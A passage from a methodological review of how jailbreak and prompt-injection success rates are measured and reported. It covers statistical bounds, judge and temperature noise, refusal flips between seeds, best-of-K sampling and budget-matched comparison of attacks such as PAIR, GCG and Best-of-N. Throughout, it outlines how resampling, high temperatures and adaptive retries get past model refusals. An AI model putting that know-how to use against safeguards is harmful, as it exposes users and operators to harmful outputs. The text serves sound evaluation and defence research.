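Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling. If the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, observing no successes in that many trials cannot halve the odds. Kaur argues that if a harm is this rare, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. For rates of 1% and 0.5% and 520 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale as a single harmful response. Both results favour the better model, because the worse model would produce about five harmful responses and the better one two or three. At 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful response favours the worse model, with a ratio of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean result. In either case, a reproducible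 harmful response proves that the model can produce one, and no number of clean prompts can prove that it cannot.

### Whether the test can tell safe models from unsafe ones

A harm rate depends on the attack, the judge and the sampling settings as well as the model. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the probability that a test succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent repetitions produce no successes, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

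Suppose a red team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reach the same ratio if the harm rates were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the team could break 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures would give a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than the single failure above. If it could break 90% of both kinds, the ratio would stay at 1 however many times it failed. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a high ASR against unsafe models is not enough to make a test informative.

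The same is true of a weak test. If a list of old jailbreaks no longer works on any current model, safe or unsafe, then q₁ and q₀ are both zero and a perfect score is no evidence of safety. Testers can check for this by running the same jailbreaks on a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe, where some should succeed. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate against them. The success rate against acceptable models, q₀, is harder to measure, but an upper limit on it is enough for a cautious calculation.

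SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes something close to a positive control. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gave an early variant of the model requests about evading screening. The variant lacked the separate classifiers that OpenAI uses in production, and it rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The first result shows that the requests can expose a model with weak refusals, which makes the second result informative. But OpenAI knew by then which task had exposed the problem, so the second result may reflect a fix that works less well on other tasks.

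### Independent trials, a fixed judge and representative prompts

The formulas assume independent trials, but near-duplicate prompts make zero successes more likely than (1 − p)ⁿ. If AdvBench's prompts counted as only one trial for each of its 58 distinct behaviours, the upper bound would be about 5% instead of 0.57%. For less extreme clustering, Kaur recommends reporting both the exact bound and one from a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to vary between clusters.

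An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt in response to the last, violates the independence assumption more severely. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages this way has run one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial. With n = 1, the exact upper bound is 95%, so a failed campaign hardly limits how often other campaigns might succeed. Someone who counted the messages as 100 trials would report a bound of 3%. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. The test in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* generated hundreds of thousands of attempts from 7,826 requests, so its attempt count overstates the number of independent trials.

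The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because it defines what counts as a success. A judge that flags borderline answers gives a higher harm rate, which can make a rare category common enough to measure. If the judge misses half of the real successes, the upper bound on the true rate doubles.

Finally, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those users were not attackers, however, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a better comparison. An adaptive attacker also makes this problem worse by looking for the kinds of request the developer never tested.

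### Near-zero rates in two system cards

Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one binary harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which yields a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were bad, so readers can estimate the share of vulnerable prompts but not the share of harmful responses.

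Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives more detail for some tests than for others. In one test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model while pursuing a hacking goal, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. The result appears in the text as "a very low attack success rate", with a chart but without the number of tasks. The security company Gray Swan ran another automated attacker, which completed no tasks with 150 attempts at each. The number of tasks is again missing, and there is no interval. With ten tasks, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks that this attacker could complete would be 26%; with 50 tasks, it would be 6%. Human testers at another company, Trajectory Labs, completed one task after about 100 hours of work on the safeguards.

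The card's child-safety results show how a perfect score can look more certain than it is. On direct harmful requests, without jailbreaks, Claude Sonnet 5 has a harmless response rate of 99.95%, plus or minus 0.05 percentage points. Opus 5 has a rate of 100.00%, but the card gives neither a margin of error for it nor the number of prompts needed to calculate one.

Anthropic's most fully reported result with zero successes comes from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The test included ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. The card gives no interval, but readers can calculate an upper bound on the attack success rate. It is 2.3% if each environment counts as a trial, or 0.23% if each of the 1,290 attempts does.

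Results without the safeguards support the more cautious figure. In that condition, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on succeeded, and these successes were confined to 11 environments. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 40 environments would have had at least one success. These results also serve as a positive control, because they show that the attacks work on an unprotected model.

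Some of OpenAI's jailbreak results are not close to zero. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but its description of the test does not state the number of prompts. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the older models' lower scores confirm that the attacks can work but may exaggerate the improvement. To test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

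For attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model resists all n attempts, which makes the number of attempts explicit. The card also describes a test of whether the model would attack forbidden targets while solving hacking problems. Astra never did, but OpenAI warns that this zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use. The card doesn't give the number of trials for this test, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of such attacks, even for the conditions OpenAI tested.

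## Variation from temperature and random seeds

Two runs of the same attack on the same prompts and model usually produce different ASRs. The standard error from a single run normally includes both this variation and the variation from the choice of prompts, but it doesn't separate them. The distinction matters because averaging over repeated runs reduces only the run-to-run variation.

### Where the randomness comes from

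One source of variation is the attack's own search, and the amount differs widely between attacks. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) used 13 attacks to generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. The standard deviation of results on a single question averaged 0.31 for PAIR and 0.44 for ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as part of another task. The maximum for yes-or-no results is 0.5. LLM-Adaptive, which builds its prompts almost deterministically, averaged 0.03. A low value doesn't mean that an attack is effective, since one that always failed would have a standard deviation of 0.

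The target model samples its response, and a language-model judge may sample its verdict too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two judges changed their verdicts when reassessing the same material. At temperature 1, the flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. This noise affects single verdicts more than averages. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times each. The typical spread of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the responses about equally well at both temperatures.

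Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but outputs can still vary, as the two judges' did. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to servers processing requests in batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one scores higher, and the later text depends on that choice.

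Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a test on a smaller model.

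*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not eliminate variation between runs, because the seed controls only the sampling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at temperature 0 changed with the type and number of GPUs, and that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual, less precise 16-bit arithmetic removed almost all of this variation.

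Rounding differences may have only a small effect on an ASR. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers JailbreakBench, puts the effect at 1 to 3 percentage points at most for models that the benchmark accessed through an outside provider. One likely reason is that rounding differences tend to appear late in a response, while a refusal comes at the start. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of one Qwen model's 91 refusals at temperature 0 began with the same few words.

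### How temperature changes the success probabilities

Temperature also changes what a study measures. When the first token decides whether the model complies, lowering the temperature pushes each prompt's success probability towards 0 if it started below 50% and towards 1 if it started above.

Temperature can also change the average score. Miller gives an example in which the probabilities of a correct answer at temperature 1 are spread evenly between one third and 1. The average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, because three quarters of the questions have a probability above one half. For a well-defended model, the average falls instead. If an attack's success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 40%, its ASR would be 20% at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0. A developer who tested only at temperature 0 would report no successful attacks on a chatbot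 that complied with one in five harmful requests in ordinary use.

The effects of very high temperatures are harder to predict. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the internal features associated with refusal were active less often at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, which suggests weaker refusals. But high temperatures also produce incoherent text that no attacker could use. Among prompts that the models answered harmlessly rather than refused at temperature 0, only about 1% of responses at temperature 2 were harmful.

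### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the success probability of prompt i, and suppose that a study draws K responses to each of n prompts and averages all the labels. This average estimates the one-shot ASR, but with less noise than a single response per prompt. (A best-of-K ASR combines the K responses differently and estimates something else.) If the draws are independent, the variance of the average is

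Var(ASR) = [ Var(pᵢ) + E[ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ] / K ] / n.

The first term, Var(pᵢ), is the between-prompt variance, which is large when some prompts are much easier to exploit than others. The second, E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], is the average within-prompt variance, which comes from randomness in individual responses. Drawing more responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt contribution to the estimate's variance, while adding prompts reduces both contributions.

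Whether resampling helps therefore depends on how the success probabilities are distributed. The table below compares three distributions, each with an average of 50%, for a study with 100 prompts.

| Success probabilities | Standard error, K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 10 | Limit for very large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
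| Half at 0, half at 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If every prompt has a success probability of 0.5, the between-prompt variance is zero and the within-prompt variance is 0.25. Ten responses per prompt then estimate the average success rate as precisely as one response from each of ten times as many prompts. If half the prompts always succeed and half always fail, the between-prompt variance is 0.25 and the within-prompt variance is zero, so sampling a prompt more than once adds no information.

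With one response per prompt, the standard error is 5 points in every row, because the two variances always add up to the p(1 − p) of the simple formula. Researchers therefore can't tell from a one-shot study which row applies. Testing at temperature 0 also doesn't make an ASR a more precise estimate for other requests. If the average stays at 50%, the standard error stays at 5 points, but all of the variance now lies between prompts, where resampling cannot reduce it. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to cut noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this shift on a test of code reasoning, where within-question noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and between-question noise at 0.2, while the total was similar.

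Resampling also helps comparisons. With K responses per prompt from each of two models, Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( [ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K] / n ),

where ω² is the variance of the true difference between the models across prompts, and σ²_A and σ²_B are their average within-prompt variances. In Miller's example there are 198 questions, ω² is 1/9, and both within-prompt variances are 1/6. Going from one response to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. As in Miller's sample-size example, the stated assumptions imply an ω² of 1/12, which would make the figures about 12.9 and 6.8. Either way, the improvement is substantial.

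New prompts would give the same sensitivity with fewer responses than resampling. By Miller's figures, about 610 questions with one response each would be as sensitive as 198 questions with ten, which takes 1,980 responses per model. Resampling makes sense when a benchmark has run out of prompts, or when attacks take a lot of compute to produce. For example, once GCG has produced an attack prompt, sampling another response from the target model takes very little compute.

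Little direct evidence shows where real jailbreaks fall in the table. Wang found that within-question noise was usually the larger part when comparing models at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but all of Wang's data come from tests of ability. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that the share of within-question noise differs between attacks. Squaring their standard deviations gives an average within-question variance of about 0.2 for ReNeLLM, out of a possible total of 0.25, so most of the noise would average out over repeated runs. For LLM-Adaptive the figure is about 0.01, so repeating the attack would change almost nothing. Both values are rough because they come from only 12 questions.

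### How often refusals flip between seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's decision about a harmful request changes from one run to the next. The study used 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in their original wording, with no jailbreak. Each of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counted as flipping at a given temperature if its five responses did not all receive the same label.

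On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase, from 5.1% to 23.6%, while Gemma 3 12B rose from 4.9% to 12.6%.

The flips at temperature 0 have two causes. The first is numerical variation between runs, which can change a model's response. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The second is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Its labels disagreed for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen gave five identical responses.

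A flip rate should not be read as an error rate. Some flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The rate also rises with the number of seeds. A request with a 5% chance of compliance has a 23% chance of flipping in five responses and a 64% chance in 20, although the model is equally stable in both cases. The rate also depends on the benchmark, because flips were most common for requests whose harmfulness is debatable. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

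Larsen also concludes that testing with a single response misclassifies 7.6% of requests. This figure is for Llama 3.1 8B and is the chance that one response, picked from a request's 20 across all four temperatures, disagrees with the majority label. Most studies use only one temperature. When each response was compared with the majority of the five at the same temperature, 1.3% disagreed at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly too low because the majority includes the response being checked.

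Misclassifying individual requests doesn't necessarily make the ASR wrong. Suppose 100 requests each succeed 30% of the time. The majority label for each is failure, so the 30 or so successes in a one-shot test all count as misclassifications. Yet the one-shot ASR of about 30% is correct, while majority voting with enough responses per request would give an ASR of zero. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, which is sensible for a developer who needs to know which requests the model handles badly. Researchers who want an ASR should average the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

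These findings concern plain requests to fairly small models, and responses to jailbreak prompts may switch between refusal and compliance more or less often. The warning that one refusal doesn't show a model will refuse the next time does apply more widely, since Nguyen and colleagues also got harmful answers by repeating unchanged requests at an ordinary temperature.

### Attack seeds and repeated verdicts

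Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied the same problem for jailbreaks in *The Great Pretender*. They tested PAIR and three other attacks: TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewordings; Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request; and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns. They ran each attack with five seeds on part of JailbreakBench, against five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges.

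The paper proposes a metric called Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), which counts a prompt as a success only if k verdicts in a row are "harmful":

CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise. The ASR for a given k is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1, and k = 1 gives the ordinary ASR. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict ASRs are too high by that amount.

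That conclusion doesn't follow, because the all-k rule produces lower numbers whenever verdicts are noisy. If each verdict on a response is harmful with probability q, the chance of k harmful verdicts is qᵏ, which shrinks as k grows unless q is 0 or 1. The rule filters out harmless responses that the judge flags by accident, but it also discards real successes. A harmful response that the judge flags 95% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts only about 60% of the time. The ten-verdict ASR is the share of prompts whose responses are judged harmful all ten times. This is a different quantity from the one-shot ASR, and no more accurate as a measure of it.

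The paper's largest effect, from judge temperature, has the same explanation. With the judge at temperature 0, the ASR was the same for one verdict as for ten. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points, with the biggest drop for Crescendo, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts. If the judge at temperature 1 still called each of Crescendo's successes harmful 90% of the time, the single-verdict ASR would fall only to about 77%, but the ten-verdict ASR would fall to 30%, close to the reported 32%. The introduction describes the 54 points as an inflation of the single-verdict ASR, but the reported numbers show a decrease in the ten-verdict ASR.

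CAS also seems to measure the judge's consistency more than the attack's. When the judge's temperature was 0, the ASR did not fall as k rose, even though the target model's temperature was 0.5. If the target had generated a new response for each verdict, some prompts would probably have failed on a later attempt. The judge apparently scored one response k times, in which case the result cannot show whether a jailbreak prompt would work again.

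For most combinations of attack, model and judge, ASRs differed by at most 20 points across the five seeds, but for Best-of-N with the larger judge they differed by up to 50. Monteuuis and colleagues consider the spread modest and say that papers comparing attacks need not report the seed. But the seed analysis used only ten prompts, so a 20-point difference is two prompts. If each of ten prompts succeeded half the time, the ASRs from five runs would typically span about 37 points by chance. Ten prompts are too few to show that seeds matter little, or that attacks would rank the same with a different seed.

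The sample size is unclear. An appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, but JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests. The calculation also treats every pair of prompt and seed as an independent trial, which makes the intervals too narrow for claims about requests outside the sample.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the attack success rate by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction, and concluded that papers need not report the temperature. Some of the movement may be noise from the small sample, but an 18-point shift is larger than many of the gaps that papers use to rank attacks, and reporting the temperature takes one line.

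### Settings, repeated runs and reporting

A study should run the target model with the same settings as the system it draws conclusions about. For a chatbot, these are the operator's defaults. If users can choose the temperature, attackers can too, so the study should cover a range of values, especially since varied responses help an attacker who can retry. Some models don't offer this choice. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. A script that sets the temperature to 0 would still run, so a study could report a setting that the model never used.

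Even where the setting works, temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable results from a commercial service. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0. Haiku 4.5's answers matched 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time.

Unlike the system under study, the judge is a measuring instrument, so setting its temperature to 0 is a reasonable way to make its verdicts more repeatable. Researchers can also average several verdicts on each response, which identifies borderline responses.

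To measure how much an attack's ASR varies, researchers must repeat the whole attack, starting from the base prompts with a new seed. Sending a finished attack prompt to the target again captures the target's randomness but not the randomness of the search that produced the prompt. If the attack searches separately for each prompt, the labels for individual prompts give a much better estimate of the variation than the overall ASRs. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs and found that an estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the results for each question.

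A single random draw can affect every prompt in a run, as when an attack learns one template and uses it for all requests, or when a team fine-tunes a model before testing it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a small Llama model several times on the same data with the same settings, and in the most extreme case its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This kind of variation can be measured only by comparing whole runs, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. With five runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with three runs, from half to more than six times.

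A paper should report the spread between runs separately from the spread between prompts. Suppose five runs on the same 100 prompts give ASRs of 58%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 66%. The average is 62%, and the standard deviation between runs is 2.9 points, which indicates how far another run on these prompts might differ. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the average, but only for these 100 prompts. For a claim about similar requests, the researchers should average the five labels for each prompt and calculate the standard error across the 100 averages. If the runs differ only through independent draws on each prompt, this standard error is about 4.1 points, and more runs on the same prompts could not reduce it below about 3.9. Reporting only the 1.3 points would make the estimate for similar requests look about three times as precise as it is.

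## How the number of attempts changes what is measured

Researchers who sample several responses to each prompt can average the labels to estimate the one-shot ASR, or they can report the best-of-K ASR, which goes up with K even if the attack is no better.

### Why one-shot and best-of-K ASR are different estimands

Suppose each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

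1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p is 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate.

Each prompt i has its own success probability pᵢ. The one-shot ASR estimates the average of pᵢ over prompts, while the best-of-K ASR estimates the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ. The first average does not determine the second. For example, two models can both have a one-shot ASR of 20% if a uniform model complies with every request 20% of the time, and an all-or-nothing model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. The uniform model's best-of-K ASR is 67% with five attempts per request and above 99.99% with 50, while the all-or-nothing model's stays at 20% for any number of attempts.

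These two models are the extremes. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ flattens as p grows, so for a given one-shot ASR a, the best-of-K ASR is highest when all prompts are equally vulnerable. It can range from a to 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ. Anthropic's prompt injection test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards came out near the lower end because the successes were confined to a few environments.

More attempts can also reverse a ranking. A model that always complies with the same 30% of requests and always refuses the rest has an ASR of 30%, however many attempts are made. A model with an independent 10% chance of complying on each attempt at any request has an ASR of 10% after one attempt but 34% after four.

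The formula fails when attempts are not independent. Retrying the same prompt at temperature 0 adds almost no successes, and in an adaptive attack p changes from one attempt to the next. Extra attempts also don't add prompts, so a best-of-100 ASR from 50 prompts is still estimated from only 50 results.

### The comparison of generation exploitation with GCG

The most detailed published example of mismatched attempts comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed. Huang and colleagues introduced generation exploitation, an attack that changes the model's sampling settings but not the request. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

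The generation exploitation test used 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight responses from each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it succeeded. The GCG test ran 500 steps of optimisation on each request and then sampled a single response. The 89% ASR for generation exploitation is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% for GCG is a one-shot rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

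Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 chances, one for each of 392 prompts it produces as it runs. Huang and colleagues' generation exploitation may well still need less computation to get one harmful answer, because preparing one GCG prompt takes far more than sampling 392 responses. But the published comparison cannot show how much of the 58-point gap comes from the settings and how much from the extra chances.

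To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 100 requests, with 49 responses per request under every setting, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2 to the original range, which had stopped at 1. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature and with the range of tokens the model sampled from.

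The per-request results explain how the best-of-49 ASR could rise while the one-shot ASR hardly moved. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. For example, if a higher temperature changes the success probabilities of two requests from 0 and 100% to 5% and 95%, the one-shot ASR stays at 50%. The best-of-49 ASR rises from 50% to 96%, because a request with a 5% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding in at least one of 49 attempts.

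Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain in ASR comes from combining varied output with many attempts, not from the settings alone. Their evidence is stronger for the 13B model than for the 7B model, whose one-shot ASR also rose noticeably with temperature.

### How far repetition gets without a jailbreak

If repeated attempts account for so much of a jailbreak's measured success, a new jailbreak should have to outperform repeating the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this comparison with the 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Chu and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but their baseline was a single response to each unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline was 31% and the best jailbreak reached 88%.

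Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. They sent each request unmodified, sampled 50 responses at temperature 2.0, and got an ASR of 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study had scored below 60% on this model.

The 83% and the 88% are not directly comparable because the two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. Two features of the test also favour the baseline. Many of the 160 requests are fairly harmless, so a model may answer them even without a jailbreak. The temperature of 2.0 is far above ordinary settings, so the result applies only where an attacker can choose the temperature. Still, a paper that reports a best-of-50 ASR without a best-of-50 baseline does not show whether its jailbreak improved on resampling alone. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend resampling as the minimum baseline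 and the Best-of-N attack as a harder one.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, sending 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. In their main experiment, which used one response per request, none of these requests had succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses, the ASR was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model following a detailed rubric. One author judged the responses without written criteria and put the figure at about 42%.

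The results with one response and with 100 are consistent with each other. Zero successes on 50 requests is compatible with a one-shot ASR of up to 5.8%, and a request with only a 0.7% chance of success per response has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. They leave open how much of the increase is real, since some of the responses were incoherent and a judge that sometimes mistakes a failure for a success is more likely to do so at least once in 100 responses than in one. They tested 50 prompts on one small model and ran the experiment only once.

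### A ranking that reversed

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception places the request inside a layered science-fiction story. The other, which they call rewriting, has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds. All four results below come from the judge with the detailed rubric.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
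|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 1 response: 32% | 5 search streams of up to 5 rounds: 64% |
| Revised set-up | 5 responses: 66% | 1 search stream of up to 5 rounds: 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original set-up and trailed by 50 in the revised one. Read separately, the two rows support opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger.

This experiment also used 50 prompts, with no repeated runs. Both gaps are larger than the 28 points that a study with 50 separate prompts per attack can reliably detect, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The cause is less clear, because going from five streams to one reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points for the search, so their effects cannot be separated. Rewriting also takes more effort for the same number of responses, because it makes extra calls to the model to rephrase the request and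 check for refusals.

DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% with five responses per request. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, it would have risen to about 85%. The lower figure suggests that some requests were much easier than others.

### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. Such a curve shows where two attacks cross, which no single ASR can.

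For an attack that simply repeats independent attempts, researchers don't need a new experiment for every value of K. They can sample n responses to each prompt, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible sets of K responses contains at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Researchers who test code-writing models have used this estimator since 2021. With 2 successes in 100 responses, it gives a best-of-50 success rate of 75%. Putting the observed 2% into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ gives only 64%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator works only up to K = n, and not for adaptive attacks, in which the order of attempts matters.

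He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose a protocol that also covers adaptive attacks. Each attack may make at most B target calls per request. Every response the target model generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses the attack uses to warm up. ASR@B is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls. The protocol reports the whole curve up to B and the average number of calls used, and records calls to the attacker's own language model separately.

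They give three reasons for counting target calls. Every attack that works only through a model's inputs and outputs has to make these calls, but only some use a second language model. Providers limit the calls and may suspend an account that sends too many suspicious requests. Outsiders can also count the calls, but can only guess how much computation a closed model uses.

He and colleagues ran 11 attacks under this protocol. The table shows four of them on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, averaged over five target models.

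| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM has the highest ASR at every budget B, but the order of the other three methods changes with B. TAP beats Best-of-N up to ten calls, ties with it at 30, and is behind at 100. PAIR has the lowest ASR at one call, passes Best-of-N by the fifth, and is last again by the tenth.

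On Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP had a higher attack success rate than Best-of-N at five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one at 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%). Only the difference at five calls is clear. At 100 calls, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.06, and readers cannot run a paired test without the per-request labels. He et al. resampled the requests to compute intervals for their curves, and they warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. The intervals do not include variation from rerunning the attacks or using a different judge.

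Attacks that make the same number of target calls can also require very different amounts of work. To reach an ASR of 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request but an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker's model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. The protocol doesn't count the length or price of responses or the human work of writing a template, and it doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks. Taking the five-call result from a run designed for 100 calls also assumes that an attacker limited to five calls would have used them in the same way.

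### Dividing a compute budget between searching and sampling

Anyone attacking an open-weight model on their own hardware faces no rate limit. What constrains them is computation, and Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measure the budget that way, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The attacker can spend FLOPs on improving the prompt or on drawing more responses to it. If improving the prompt at step t costs Cₜ and each response drawn at that step costs about Sₜ, an attacker who takes T steps and draws nₜ responses at each must satisfy

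Σ (Cₜ + nₜSₜ) ≤ B,

where B is now the compute budget. The attacker's aim is to make the most harmful response as harmful as possible.

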